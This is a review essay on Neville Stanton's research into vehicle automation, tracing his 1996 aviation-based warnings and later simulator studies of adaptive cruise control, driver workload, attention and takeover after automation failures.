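# Neville Stanton's early warnings on vehicle automation: drive-by-wire and adaptive cruise control

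## The 1996 argument from aviation accidents

Neville Stanton is a psychologist and emeritus professor at the University of Southampton who studies human factors, or how people work with machines. He worked on vehicle automation as well as warning about it. The University of Southampton, in *Emeritus Professor Neville Stanton*, credits his research on adaptive cruise control with contributing to the first commercial version in Jaguar cars.

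In *From Fly-by-Wire to Drive-by-Wire* (1996), Stanton and Philip Marsden of the University of Salford argued that automation would soon cause the same problems in cars that it had caused in airliners. They based their predictions about drivers on accident reports and psychological theory, without running an experiment. Stanton began testing some of these predictions in a driving simulator in 1997.

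Ordinary cruise control holds whatever speed the driver sets. Adaptive cruise control (ACC) also slows the car to keep a gap to the vehicle ahead, while the driver still steers. Mitsubishi Motors (1998) dates its version, Preview Distance Control, to January 1995 and describes it as a world first. According to Autonomous Vehicle International, that system used a laser sensor in the front bumper and a small camera at the rear-view mirror to detect a closing gap, then eased off the accelerator or changed down a gear. It could not operate the brakes, so a driver closing fast on a slow lorry still had to notice the need to brake and do so. Engineers working on a laser system for the Japanese-market Lexus LS400 gave reduced driver workload as ACC's selling point in *Development of Laser Radar Cruise Control System* (1998).

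Strictly, "drive-by-wire" means that electronic links replace the mechanical ones between the driver's controls and the vehicle, as they do between the pilot's controls and the wings of a fly-by-wire aircraft. A car with electronic steering may still leave all the driving to the driver. Stanton and Marsden use the term more loosely, for the automation of the driver's tasks in general, and their argument concerns only this looser sense.

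In human factors, mental workload is how much of a person's attention a task demands. Over-reliance, often called complacency, means trusting a system beyond what it can do, or no longer checking it. A mode error is acting as if a system were in one mode when it is in another. For example, a driver who believes ACC is keeping the distance to the car ahead, when only ordinary cruise control is on, will brake too late.

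### The case for automating the driver

In 1989, the popular magazine *Quest* wrote that in the car of the future "the driver can sit back and watch an in-car video or snooze". Stanton and Marsden found three more sober arguments for such cars, concerning stress, error and sales.

Driving in heavy traffic or bad weather is stressful, and frustrated drivers take more risks. Stanton and Marsden argue that automating some of the work will help only if the stress comes from having to react to the traffic. If it comes from sitting in the traffic, automation will bring no relief, and it may add to the frustration by stopping drivers from driving in ways that relieve tension.

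The paper's safety argument starts from the claim that 95% of British car accidents involve driver error, a figure taken from a television documentary. The paper then takes 27 errors from a 1990 survey of drivers by the psychologist James Reason and colleagues and lists a technical fix for each in a table, which does not mention ACC. It proposes a collision avoidance system for twelve of the errors, such as misjudging a gap or failing to see a pedestrian step out, navigation or route planning for six, and an automatic gearbox for trying to drive off in third gear.

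They answer that these fixes help by reducing the driver's workload, which is rarely too high. Overload does harm performance, but they saw little evidence that drivers come near it except in exceptional circumstances. Perhaps, then, automation should be reserved for those circumstances. They concede that their analogy with aviation is weak here, since they regard automation as an operational necessity in an airliner but an optional extra in a car.

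They don't address another weakness in the safety argument. Elsewhere in the paper they write that accidents from driver error stem mainly from risk-taking, alcohol and traffic violations, but the table consists almost entirely of slips and misjudgements. A car that prevented all 27 errors in the table could therefore leave much of the accident toll unchanged.

They find little to dispute in the claim that automation helps sell cars, since it gives manufacturers something to advertise. They also accept that good ergonomics may not be what persuades a buyer.

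### Four problems from the cockpit

Airlines had expected automation to lighten the crew's work. According to Stanton and Marsden, it did so mostly in routine flight, where there was already little to do, and left crews bored. Around take-off and landing, it gave busy pilots more information to process. They call this a shortfall in expected benefits. One of their cases is the Eastern Air Lines L-1011 that flew into the Florida Everglades on 29 December 1972. The autopilot had disconnected by accident, and nobody noticed the descent because the three crew members and a fourth person in the cockpit were busy with a minor malfunction. The accident was certainly a failure of monitoring, but it is less clearly an example of boredom or too much information.

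Both unreliable and reliable equipment can cause problems. People switch off a device that keeps failing. An intermittent fault is worse, because the device can seem sound until it is needed. Delta flight 1141 crashed just after take-off from Dallas–Fort Worth in 1988, partly because of such a fault in the system that should have warned the crew that they had not configured the aircraft for take-off. People also tend to rely too much on a device that has worked for years.

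Their main example of over-reliance is a China Airlines Boeing 747SP that fell from 41,000 to 9,500 feet off the coast of California. They date it to February 1989, but the US National Transportation Safety Board dated it to 19 February 1985 in its *China Airlines Boeing 747-SP Accident Report* (1986), and reported two serious injuries among the 274 people on board. One of the four engines had lost power. The autopilot had no control of the rudder, so it could counter the resulting pull only with the ailerons and spoilers on the wings, and the aircraft kept losing speed while the crew tried to restart the engine. When the captain disconnected the autopilot to lower the nose by hand, the aircraft rolled further to the right and went into an uncontrolled descent through cloud.

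Stanton and Marsden write that the investigators treated over-dependence on the autopilot as a major feature of the incident. The NTSB, however, gives the probable cause as the captain's preoccupation with the malfunction and his failure to monitor his instruments, and lists over-reliance on the autopilot only as a contributing factor.

They cite the collision of two 747s at Tenerife as an example of the loss of skill. Spanish investigators attributed it in part to the KLM captain's lack of recent route flying, but nothing in their account involves automation. The Indian Airlines Airbus A320 that crashed short of the runway at Bangalore is a better example, though they again get the details wrong, giving the date as 2 February 1990 and the toll as 94 deaths among the 146 on board. The US Federal Aviation Administration's *Airbus A320-231* gives 14 February and 92 deaths.

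The captain at Bangalore was on the first of ten route checks and was flying by hand. The flight directors, which show a pilot how to steer and pitch the aircraft, were still on. The automatic thrust system was in open descent mode, in which the engines stay at idle and the pilot must control speed by following the flight director's pitch guidance. The speed fell from the intended 132 knots to 106 before the crew recognised the danger, and by then the engines could not build up thrust in time. The FAA account implies that if the crew had switched both flight directors off, the system would have gone back to adjusting thrust to hold the target speed. According to the FAA's *Indian Airlines Flt 605 A320 VT-EPN Accident Report* (2022), the Indian court of inquiry could not identify why the aircraft entered open descent so late in the approach, although it pointed to a most probable cause.

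Stanton and Marsden attribute this crash to poor training. It looks at least as much like a mode error, which belongs with their fourth problem, equipment that induces mistakes. Their example of that problem is the inertial navigation system, into which pilots typed the co-ordinates of points along the route. One wrong entry took a Delta L-1011 about 60 miles off its assigned track over the Atlantic, where it nearly collided with a Continental 747.

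The wrong dates do not weaken the argument. The choice of cases is a more serious problem, because a collection of accidents cannot show how many others automation prevented. In 2007 Young, Stanton and Harris attempted a count in *Driving automation*, using two decades of accidents that destroyed modern Airbus and Boeing airliners. They classed nine as automation-related and 16 as not, and gave the correct years for both the China Airlines and Bangalore cases. They called the count coarse because it ignored how many aircraft of each type were flying. It also had no comparison with less automated aircraft, so it does not show whether automation had made flying safer or more dangerous overall.

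### Bainbridge's ironies

Much of the reasoning had already appeared in *Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983), which was mainly about industrial process plants but included some examples from the flight deck. Bainbridge observed that a designer who thinks the human operator is unreliable automates whatever can be automated. This leaves the operator with an arbitrary collection of tasks: watching the machine and taking over when it fails.

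People are poorly suited both to monitoring automation and to taking over from it. Bainbridge cites vigilance studies in which even highly motivated people could not watch a display effectively for more than about half an hour when little happened on it. Manual skill also decays without use, yet operators usually have to take over when something has already gone wrong and they need more skill than usual. She also noted that an automatic controller can hide a failure by compensating for it until it no longer can, which fairly describes the China Airlines incident two years later. Her last irony is that the most successful automated systems, which rarely need human intervention, may require the most investment in operator training.

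Stanton and Marsden cite her once, alongside four other references, but their warning that automation makes easy tasks boring and difficult tasks harder is close to her own. They extended the argument to cars, which are operated by an untrained public, and listed what might go wrong.

### Predictions for cars

Gathered from different parts of the 1996 paper, the specific predictions are these:

1. A collision avoidance system will fail to detect an obstacle.
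2. An intermittent fault will stay hidden until a critical moment, such as just before a high-speed crash.
3. Drivers will come to depend on a system and use it outside its design limits, for example ACC on roads other than motorways.
4. Driving skills will fade through lack of practice, which will make drivers more dependent still and less able to take over.
5. Drivers will give the system wrong settings, such as the wrong target speed or following distance in ACC.
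6. Drivers will make mode errors, above all where one control has several functions and the car does not make its current mode plain.
7. Drivers will take more risks because the car feels safer.

Most of these predictions are worded with "could", and none includes a rate. A single confirmed case would fulfil several of them, so they are not very informative until someone measures how often the predicted event occurs and compares that with ordinary driving. The paper also predicts that drivers will distrust unreliable systems and prefer manual control. Distrust and over-reliance are both plausible, but a theory that allows for either needs to state in advance how reliable a system must be to produce each. The claim about skill is the most testable of the seven, because an experimenter can compare people who have driven with automation and people who have not.

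The seventh rests on risk homeostasis, the psychologist Gerald Wilde's theory that people have a target level of risk and adjust their behaviour to stay at it. According to the theory, people drive more cautiously on icy roads and less cautiously when they have seat belts. Proponents maintain that accident losses return to their old level within two years of a safety measure, and that a lasting difference requires shifting the target itself by changing the advantages and disadvantages of risky driving. Stanton and Marsden conclude that automation would make the effect worse.

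The theory is disputed. They call its central assumption controversial, and Wilde devoted part of a 1988 article to "dissension" about the theory. If it were strictly true, their other warnings would also carry less weight, because drivers who noticed that automation had made the road more dangerous would compensate by taking more care. A weaker version, in which drivers offset part of a safety gain by driving faster or paying less attention, is easier to believe and doesn't require a fixed target level of risk. Young and colleagues suggest a similar effect for anti-lock brakes and stability control, which may tempt drivers to push harder because they know they have a safety net.

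### Co-operative automation

Stanton and Marsden's remedy was to take more care over the allocation of function, which means deciding which tasks go to the human, the machine or both. The traditional tool was a list of what people and machines each do better, first drawn up by Paul Fitts in 1951. Bainbridge had already reported the objection that such lists ignore how the two will work together and how the human will stay skilled and motivated. Stanton and Marsden favoured a longer procedure in which engineers propose technical solutions, human factors specialists propose solutions that rely on people, and the two teams then combine them, test the result and revise it. As an illustration, they charted seven driving tasks, from signalling to stopping, by how well each suited humans and machines, and warned that nobody had validated the positions.

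They expected "co-operative" automation to be best for most driving tasks. For example, the driver brakes when there is no automation, and the car brakes when there is full automation. With co-operative automation, the car brakes if the driver does not, and the driver can override it.

ACC does not fit this scheme neatly, although the driver can override it at any time. ACC controls the speed and the driver steps in when it falls short, whereas in co-operative braking the driver brakes and the machine covers the driver's lapses. Co-operative braking therefore keeps the driver in practice and gives them a reason to watch the road. If Bainbridge was right about monitoring, this difference matters more than the ability to override ACC. Young and colleagues later backed a similar idea, using ACC's radar to show drivers how soon they would reach the car in front instead of simply taking over speed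 control.

Stanton and Marsden wanted designers to involve the driver in automation, and wrote that they were "not calling for an end to the automation race".

### Pilots and drivers

Lessons from airliners may not all apply to cars. Airlines select and train their pilots, who fly in pairs. Banks, Plant and Stanton, in *Driving aviation forward*, point out that US regulators have formally defined the roles of the pilot who flies and the pilot who monitors. No equivalent exists for the driver of an automated car, and drivers receive no formal training in what their systems can and cannot do. Aircraft designers have also tended to keep the pilot as a manager of the automation, while the traditional vision for cars is that the driver eventually becomes a passenger.

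These differences mostly strengthen the 1996 warning. Banks and colleagues argue that if mode errors persist among highly trained and closely regulated pilots, drivers will make them too. The road is also a harder setting. Young and colleagues describe aviation as relatively simple, where interactions between aircraft are carefully controlled, whereas drivers must deal with pedestrians and other drivers who act unexpectedly at close range.

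Drivers also usually have less time to recover than pilots. The China Airlines crew had about two minutes between asking for a lower altitude, with the engine already out, and losing control, and they then had more than 30,000 feet in which to recover. Pilots get this time from their height, and the crew at Bangalore had run out of it. A driver at 70 miles per hour covers about 31 metres every second and may be two seconds behind the next car. Bainbridge argued that when failures unfold within a few seconds, a reliable automatic response is necessary, and that if engineers cannot provide one and the consequences of failure are unacceptable, they should not build the system. Her example of such a process was a nuclear reactor, which she contrasted with an aircraft, and by her test a car in traffic is more like the reactor.

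Some differences favour the car, however. A driver using ACC still steers and so, unlike a pilot on autopilot, has a reason to look at the road. A car can usually stop, while an aircraft in flight cannot. A driver who uses ACC only on motorways, as its designers intended, brakes by hand everywhere else, so the prediction of lost skill is the least secure of those borrowed from aviation, at least for ACC alone. The prediction about takeover is more secure, but it depends on whether a driver who is steering and watching the road can notice that ACC has stopped slowing the car, and brake, within two or three seconds, which aviation accident reports could not establish.

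## Simulator experiments on adaptive cruise control, 1997 to 2007

Stanton, Young and McCaulder investigated this question in *Drive-by-wire* (1997). Twelve students with a mean age of 21 drove a simulator at the University of Southampton that used the front half of a Ford Orion.

### The 1997 experiment

The Orion faced a screen about two metres wide. *Taking the load off* (Young and Stanton, 2004) reports that a vehicle 200 metres ahead took up a single pixel. The car did not move, so drivers could see acceleration but not feel it.

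Each student made three two-minute drives behind another car on a straight road. They drove the first by hand and the second with ACC, and in the third the ACC failed without warning. They were also told to judge whether pairs of rotated matchstick figures were the same, but only when the driving allowed it, so more correct answers meant a lower workload. The average number of correct answers rose from 22.2 by hand to 31.3 with ACC, according to *Effects of adaptive cruise control and highly automated driving on workload*, a 2014 review by de Winter, Happee, Stanton and colleagues.

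When the ACC failed, four of the twelve hit the car in front, two steered clear of it, and six both steered and braked.

Accounts of the failure differ. Stanton, Young and McCaulder write that the ACC accelerated into the lead car, but Young and Stanton (1997), in *Automotive automation*, write that it failed to detect the lead car braking. The first account fits better with the 2004 description of the experiment, in which the lead car held a constant 50 mph. The difference matters because a braking car shows brake lights, whereas a driver whose own car speeds up has to notice that the car in front looks bigger, although in a real car they would also feel the acceleration.

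Four out of twelve is a third, but with so few drivers the exact 95% confidence interval runs from roughly 10% to 65%. No manual drivers faced a comparable emergency, such as the car in front braking hard, so the experiment cannot show that using ACC made the students slower to react.

The 1997 experiment also had little to do with long drives or lost skill. Young and Stanton cite it to support their doubt that a driver who has travelled for at least 30 minutes with both speed and steering automated could take over in time if one of the systems failed. But the students in the experiment had used ACC for only a few minutes and had steered throughout. That is too short a time to forget how to brake, so whatever went wrong had a different cause from the fading of skill that Stanton and Marsden had predicted.

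Nilsson had already compared ACC with manual driving in *Safety effects of adaptive cruise controls in critical traffic situations* (1995), in a simulator with a moving platform. Ten people drove with ACC and ten without. When they came upon a stationary queue, which the ACC could not detect, four of the ACC drivers and one of the manual drivers crashed into it. The difference was not statistically significant. By Fisher's exact test, a gap at least this large would occur about 30% of the time if ACC had no effect.

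Young and Stanton report the same result as 80% of the collisions occurring with ACC engaged. The percentage is correct, but it doesn't show that there were only five collisions, four of them with ACC. They also don't mention that Nilsson's drivers coped well with two other emergencies. De Winter and colleagues report that everyone avoided a collision both when a vehicle suddenly pulled out and when the car in front braked hard. Drivers with ACC braked slightly sooner than drivers without it, after 1.11 seconds against 1.17 when the vehicle pulled out, and after 1.33 against 1.49 when the car in front braked. In the second case, they had heard a sound indicating that the ACC had reached its braking limit.

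### Whether ACC reduces workload

Stanton and Young suspected that the underlying problem was underload, meaning a workload so low that performance suffers. The rise from 22.2 to 31.3 correct answers seemed to show that ACC lowered the workload. But the students always drove by hand first, so they had already had practice with the simulator and the matchstick figures when they used ACC. In 2004 Young and Stanton called this "a notable flaw" and judged practice the more likely cause of the improvement.

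By then they had run a better-controlled experiment, reported in *Automotive automation*. Thirty drivers, who had held a full licence for an average of 6.9 years, practised for half an hour and then drove for ten minutes in each of four conditions, in random order: manual driving, ACC, active steering (which keeps the car in its lane automatically), and both systems together. The drivers followed a car at 70 mph on a road with bends, judged the same kind of figures, and rated their workload after each drive on the NASA-TLX, a questionnaire on which a higher score means a more demanding task.

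Secondary-task scores averaged 106 for manual driving, 114 with ACC, 179 with active steering and 215 with both. The NASA-TLX ratings, in the same order, were 63.3, 61.4, 35.4 and 19.6. On both measures, every difference between conditions was statistically significant except the one between manual driving and ACC. So ACC alone had no clear effect on workload, which agrees with Nilsson's finding but not with the study of the twelve students.

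Young and Stanton thought the straight road in the earlier study might explain the conflict. Drivers there had hardly any steering to do, so controlling speed could have been most of their work, and ACC would then have made a noticeable difference. Some of the 30 drivers said that on bends ACC seemed to force them along when they would normally have slowed down. This might have cancelled out any relief ACC gave them on the straights.

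The experiments in *Taking the load off* tested this explanation and did not support it. Twelve drivers followed a car at a steady 70 mph along a straight road, this time with the order of conditions balanced. They rated ACC as less demanding than manual driving, but they did not get significantly more figures right. Another twelve drove on the road with bends, behind a car that braked firmly to about 30 mph and accelerated again every 14 to 54 seconds. With ACC, these drivers got more figures right and also rated the driving as less demanding.

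Young and Stanton concluded that experienced drivers need no attention to follow a car at constant speed, so ACC frees up attention only when the traffic speeds up and slows down. This is probably mostly right, but it does not explain why adding ACC to active steering still raised the scores on the straight road. They suggest that drivers who controlled their own speed kept glancing at the speedometer, which would mean that holding a constant speed takes some attention.

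The table gives the average number of correct answers in the experiments described so far and in one that Stanton, Young, Walker and colleagues reported in *Automating the drivers control tasks* (2001). The drives and procedures differed, so the scores are comparable only within a row.

| Experiment | Drivers | Manual | ACC | ACC and steering | Gain from ACC alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1997, fixed order | 12 | 22.2 | 31.3 | not tested | 41% |
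| 1997 follow-up | 27 | 106 | 114 | 215 | 8% |
| 2001 | 20 | 73.3 | 77.9 | 152.6 | 6% |
| 2004, straight road | 12 | 129.0 | 136.8 | 200.5 | 6% |
| 2004, varying speed | 12 | 125.0 | 146.6 | 223.8 | 17% |

The 1997 experiment shows by far the largest gain from ACC, even though the lead car's constant speed gave the ACC almost nothing to do. Practice would explain that gain. If so, ACC may have lowered the students' workload very little, which undermines the claim that it caused the crashes by lowering workload. But automating the steering as well raised scores by at least half in every experiment that included it.

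### Later failures and reaction times

In a 1998 review in *Ergonomics*, Stanton and Young distinguished passive drivers, who did not intervene when the automation failed, from active drivers, who took control. They connected this with locus of control, which is whether people believe events depend on their own actions or on outside forces. The distinction would help a designer only if a test before the drive could identify the passive drivers, because calling people passive after they did not brake only restates the result.

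The 2001 experiment added the comparison with manual driving that had been missing. The same 20 people drove with and without automation, and the car in front braked hard. De Winter and colleagues write that the ACC drivers had more rear-end collisions than the manual drivers, but they give the figures as "4 vs. 17 out of 20 drivers", which in that order would mean that ACC prevented most of the crashes. The numbers are probably reversed, with 17 drivers crashing with ACC and 4 without, because the review lists the experiment among those in which ACC drivers did worse, and Stanton was an author of both the experiment and the review. If so, the experiment is by far the strongest evidence in the series that ACC makes an emergency more dangerous.

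Slow reactions might not be the whole cause, because ACC also followed the car in front more closely, which leaves even an alert driver less time to brake. In the 1997 follow-up, the average gap was 177 (apparently in metres) when people drove manually and 124 with ACC. In 2004 Young and Stanton again found that people left a larger gap than ACC did.

In his doctoral thesis of 2000, Young tested how 44 drivers responded when the automation failed, with no obvious warning, just as the lead car began to brake. De Winter and colleagues report that 27 drivers responded when only ACC was on and 25 when the steering was automated too, a negligible difference. Having already experienced a failure made a much larger difference, as only 16 of the 44 drivers responded in the first trial but 36 did in the second.

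The other 28 drivers, or 64%, missed the first failure. Missing a failure may not be quite the same as crashing, but the figure suggests that the 1997 crash rate of one third was not just a chance result from a small sample.

*Back to the future* (Young and Stanton, 2007) measured how quickly skilled and unskilled drivers braked at two levels of automation. It reports a "striking increase" in reaction times compared with data collected earlier from manual driving. Any difference in the emergencies or the drivers could therefore be mistaken for an effect of automation. The thesis also used two levels of automation, so the two sets of results may not be independent.

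In *Driver behaviour with adaptive cruise control* (2005), Stanton and Young varied the amount of traffic and how much information the ACC gave the driver, and measured several psychological states. The ACC did not fail in this experiment. ACC reduced workload, stress and situation awareness (the driver's grasp of what is happening on the road), but left trust unchanged. The trust result is slightly awkward for anyone who expects over-reliance, although people might say they trust a system no more than before and still stop checking it.

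In his 2019 editorial *Driving Automation and Autonomy*, Stanton writes that the 1997 study had been "replicated many times" with the same findings, and he includes the 2005 study in his list. This overstates the support from the 2005 study, which could replicate the result about workload but not the one about crashes. Young and Stanton had also attributed the 1997 drop in workload with ACC alone to practice. De Winter and colleagues list a 2007 study by Young and Stanton with four groups of differing skill. One group of 30 matches the drivers in the 1997 follow-up in mean age, proportion of women and workload ratings, so they are almost certainly the same people.

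### Malleable attention

Young and Stanton explained the danger of underload with their malleable attentional resources theory, which they set out most fully in *Attention and automation*. They proposed that a driver's pool of attention shrinks when demand falls, leaving less in reserve than a fixed pool would. Applied psychologists usually treated the pool as fixed for the length of an experiment, which implies that a driver with less to do has more attention in reserve.

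Suppose, for illustration, that a driver has an attentional capacity of 100 units, that ordinary driving takes 60 and that dealing with an ACC failure takes 80. If that capacity is fixed, the driver can cope with the failure whatever they were doing beforehand. But if an easy automated drive has reduced that capacity to 50, they can't cope, even though they would have managed a few minutes earlier when driving by hand.

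The two views also differ on how performance changes as a task gets harder. With a fixed pool, performance stays level until demand approaches the limit and then falls, whereas with a malleable pool it should be best at moderate demand and worse when demand is low or high. In his 2019 editorial, Stanton added that drivers are slow to take over because the pool needs time to grow back. On timing, *Attention and automation* says only that capacity may change in the "relatively short term".

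To measure the pool, Young and Stanton recorded drivers' eye movements and calculated an attention ratio:

attention ratio = correct answers on the secondary task ÷ total time spent looking at it

A driver who gets 60 figures right in 60 seconds of looking has a ratio of 1. Another who gets 90 right in 120 seconds has a ratio of 0.75, with more correct in total but fewer per second. If the pool of attention were fixed, both should get about as many right per second of looking. Young and Stanton found that the ratio fell as workload fell, and took this as evidence that the pool had shrunk.

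A more ordinary explanation is that someone driving by hand has to snatch glances at the figures and answer quickly, while someone whose car is steering itself can take their time. That would lower the ratio without any change in capacity. Other psychologists had already suggested that people don't raise their effort when a task is undemanding. Young and Stanton preferred their theory partly because it didn't rely on effort or motivation, but the ratio alone doesn't show whether drivers had less capacity or were more relaxed.

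They also saw that the theory, if true, would limit what their own method could measure. A secondary task measures how much attention driving takes only if the driver's total available attention stays the same. If that total changes, a higher score on the secondary task still shows that driving has become easier, but not by how much.

Stanton, Young and Walker, in *The psychology of driving automation*, a published discussion with the cognitive scientist Donald Norman, went further and argued that automation is unlikely to leave the driver any spare capacity. This is hard to believe. Attention may shrink somewhat, but drivers with both systems evidently had plenty left, since they got about twice as many matchstick figures right as manual drivers.

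### Feedback and expectation

Norman had argued instead, in *The "Problem" with Automation* (1990), that automation does harm because it is badly designed. It is intelligent enough to do the job in normal conditions but doesn't keep the operator informed, so when it fails the operator doesn't know what state things are in. He thought designers should make it either more intelligent or less so. His argument would imply that the students in the 1997 experiment crashed because nothing in the car told them that the ACC had stopped keeping its distance.

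A fair test would give two groups of drivers the same failure and only one group a useful display. The 1997 experiment had no such comparison, and the 2005 study varied the information but had no failure. A 2006 simulator study of 60 drivers by Lee and colleagues gives Norman some support. De Winter and colleagues report that drivers in that study took over effectively when warned that the ACC had reached its limit. This doesn't settle the matter, because warnings could also work if malleable attention were the real problem, by giving drivers' attentional capacity a little time to recover.

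Nilsson attributed the crashes to drivers' mistaken expectations, not to workload or loss of alertness. The drivers thought the ACC would deal with the queue and waited for it to do so. The other two emergencies support this explanation. The same drivers, using the same ACC, braked promptly when a vehicle pulled out in front of them. If their attention had shrunk, they should have been slow then too, unless that emergency demanded much less of them.

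Young's thesis supports the same conclusion. In the follow-up experiment, automating the steering as well as using ACC cut the workload rating from 61.4 to 19.6. If drivers miss sudden failures because low workload has shrunk their attention, many more should have missed the failure with both systems on, but 27 of 44 responded in one condition and 25 of 44 in the other. A sample of that size could hide a modest effect but is unlikely to hide a large one. Responses rose from 16 in the first trial to 36 in the second, as one would expect if drivers had just learned that the system could fail. Young and Stanton called the prediction about sudden failures probably the most important one their theory makes, and wrote in *Attention and automation* that nobody had yet tested it with the theory in mind, but the thesis results were already a reason to doubt it.

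## Later experiments on attention, takeover and skill loss

In 2014, de Winter and colleagues pooled 37 studies comparing manual and automated driving, with 1,049 participants in total. They converted all workload questionnaire scores to a scale from 0 to 100%. Across 32 studies, the average rating was 43.5% for manual driving, 38.6% with ACC and 22.7% when the car steered as well. In the twelve studies with a visual secondary task, drivers with ACC completed 112% as many items as manual drivers, and drivers with ACC and automated steering completed 261% as many.

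ACC therefore causes only mild underload. The driver still has to look at the road and correct the steering at least every three seconds, which leaves little time for anything else. Once the car steers too, the driver can look away for much longer. In a simulator study by Carsten and colleagues, people used a DVD player for 2.6% of the time when driving manually, 4.0% with ACC and 32.5% with ACC and automatic steering. If low workload is what makes drivers slow to respond, ACC alone should do little harm, and adding automatic steering should do much more.

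Stanton, Young and their colleagues ran eight of the twelve secondary-task studies, so those figures do not independently confirm Stanton and Young's results. The 261% average also depends partly on one experiment with ten people, in which output rose more than fivefold. Without it, the average would be about 227%. The questionnaire ratings come from a wider range of laboratories, and they fell in all 15 studies that compared manual driving with the two systems together.

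The review grouped together all systems that control both speed and steering, including those that let the driver stop watching the road. Under partial automation, the driver must keep watching and be ready to act at any time. Stapel, Mullakkal-Babu and Happee (2019), in *Automated driving reduces perceived workload, but monitoring causes higher cognitive load*, counted six of the review's conditions as partial automation, and in those workload ratings fell by 13.5 points instead of 21.

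Stapel and colleagues had 16 people drive a Tesla Model S on Dutch motorways, with and without its automation, while responding to sounds. Slower responses indicate that driving is taking up more attention. Tesla owners rated automated driving as less demanding than manual driving, and newcomers rated the two about the same. But the responses to the sounds indicated a higher load with the automation on, especially in complex traffic. Stapel and colleagues concluded that drivers underestimate how demanding it is to monitor the car attentively. The sample is small, but if they are right, a driver who finds partial automation very easy may have stopped supervising the car.

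### Emergencies and warning time

De Winter and colleagues also gathered reaction times in emergencies. Automation made drivers slower in many of the experiments, including these from their review:

| Emergency | Automation | Manual (seconds) | Automated (seconds) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Car ahead slows suddenly and ACC's brakes fail | ACC | 0.81 | 1.59 |
| Car ahead drives through a red light | ACC | 0.82 | 1.43 |
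| Car ahead brakes, on a test track | ACC | 2.0 | 2.7 |
| Another vehicle cuts in | ACC | 1.34 | 3.21 |
| Car ahead brakes hard and speed control fails | ACC and steering | 0.85 | 1.60 |
| Wild animal runs onto the road | ACC and steering | 0.94 | 1.51 |

At 70 miles per hour, the difference in the top row means the car travels about 24 metres farther before the driver reacts. But a slow reaction is dangerous only if the automation isn't already dealing with the problem.

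Nilsson's study is one of several counterexamples. A simulator study of 11 people found no significant difference between ACC and manual driving in four emergencies that called for hard braking. In another study, 58% of manual drivers continued through a yellow light and ran the red, compared with 13% of ACC drivers and 30% of those with both systems on. Kircher and colleagues found that drivers mostly took control when the automation was about to reach its limits and didn't intervene when it could handle the situation.

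The amount of warning seems to explain much of this variation. In an experiment by Flemisch and colleagues, the automation failed two seconds before a bend while drivers were busy with a task on a display. An alarm sounded only at the moment of failure, and all five drivers left the road. Gold and colleagues gave inattentive drivers a takeover request five or seven seconds before they would reach a stationary object, and the drivers avoided it. Those with five seconds checked their mirrors less and were more likely to brake than to steer around the object. De Winter and colleagues concluded that almost everyone crashes after a sudden failure with very little time to respond, and almost everyone avoids a collision after a timely warning. Both parts of that conclusion are based on extreme cases, one of which involved only five people.

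Stanton and Young had studied silent failures, which give the driver no warning. Strand and colleagues compared two groups of 18 drivers whose automation failed silently as the car ahead braked hard. The collision rate was 43% with both systems on and 22% with ACC alone. The underload account predicts this difference, but Young had found almost none in his thesis. Neither experiment was large enough to settle the question.

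Nilsson, Strand and colleagues compared several silent ACC failures and found that the most dangerous was one in which the ACC braked, but not hard enough. A driver who feels the car slowing has some reason to think the system is working, which fits Norman's argument about poor feedback.

Some real cars give drivers far less than five to seven seconds of warning. *Research on Takeover Safety of Intelligent Vehicles Based on Accident Scenarios* describes tests of two cars in situations that made them drift out of their lane. One warned the driver an average of 0.56 seconds before leaving the lane, and the other 0.47 seconds. A driver who waited for the warning would have had almost no chance of correcting the steering in time.

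### Expectation and alertness

In *How do drivers respond to silent automation failures?*, Bianchi Piccinini, Lehtonen and colleagues tried to work out why drivers react more slowly when automation fails silently. In a simulator with a moving platform, 49 people followed a van at 100 km/h, first with ordinary cruise control and then with ACC. The van braked six times in each drive, and the ACC did not respond to the third and sixth. Nobody had told the drivers that it might fail.

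The drivers braked later with ACC than with ordinary cruise control, and later at the first ACC failure than at the second. Afterwards, 27 said they had noticed a failure because the car didn't slow down as they expected, and 12 because they were getting too close to the van. Nine had noticed no failure. The ACC drive always came second, so tiredness may have added to the delay.

The researchers compared two explanations, one based on expectation and the other on reduced alertness. Both models use looming, the rate at which the vehicle ahead appears to grow, which they express as one divided by the time to collision. The driver gathers evidence for braking and brakes when the total reaches 1:

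evidence gained per second = k × (looming seen − looming expected) − m + random noise

Here, k is how strongly the driver responds to unexpected looming, and m stands for everything else that bears on whether to brake.

In the expectation model, drivers with ACC respond late because they expect some looming before a working ACC slows the car. For example, if looming reaches 0.20 per second, which means five seconds to a collision, a driver using ordinary cruise control expects none and registers a difference of 0.20. A driver with ACC who expects 0.13 registers a difference of only 0.07, and gathers evidence about a third as fast. In the alertness model, drivers with ACC expect no looming, but monitoring the system has dulled their response, so k is lower. To fit the data, the researchers had to cut k from 4.8 to 1.6, which also means drivers gather evidence about a third as fast.

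The expectation model predicted average braking times with ACC from the cruise-control data alone. The alertness model fitted the ACC data better, even on a standard measure that penalises its extra parameter. It also predicted a shorter delay when the van braked harder. The results trended that way, but the effect was not statistically significant. Bianchi Piccinini and colleagues lean towards the expectation explanation, but their results rule out neither, and both could be true. Reduced alertness is close to what malleable attentional resources theory proposes.

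Drivers who expect automation to fail don't always respond when it does. *The effects of driving with different levels of unreliable automation* (de Winter, Stanton and colleagues, 2016) reports two simulator experiments in which 51 drivers had to intervene about once every three minutes. They responded quickly to a stop sign, a crossing pedestrian or a braking car. But when the automation slowed the car for a red light and then switched itself off, they often let the car roll on. Nothing on the road showed when the automation had failed, and at such a low speed the failure may not have felt urgent.

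A quick takeover is not necessarily safe, either, because a driver can touch the brake as soon as an alarm sounds without understanding what is happening. In *Coming Back into the Loop*, Louw, Markkula and colleagues (2017) used simulated fog to hide the road from some of their 75 drivers while the car drove itself. After the fog lifted, the car ahead sometimes braked hard. Drivers who had seen less of the road took longer to switch off the automation, but they began to brake or swerve no later than the others. Collisions were linked to starting to avoid the other car too late, rather than to a long takeover time. The drivers who crashed had typically started with less than about 3.3 seconds left.

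### Takeovers without time pressure

Some takeovers can be planned well in advance, such as when a car that drives itself only on motorways nears its exit. In *Takeover Time in Highly Automated Vehicles*, Eriksson and Stanton (2017) measured how long 26 drivers in a simulator took to take or hand back control without time pressure. The car travelled at 70 mph and prompted them to switch every 30 to 45 seconds. The experimenters told them to comply only when they felt safe.

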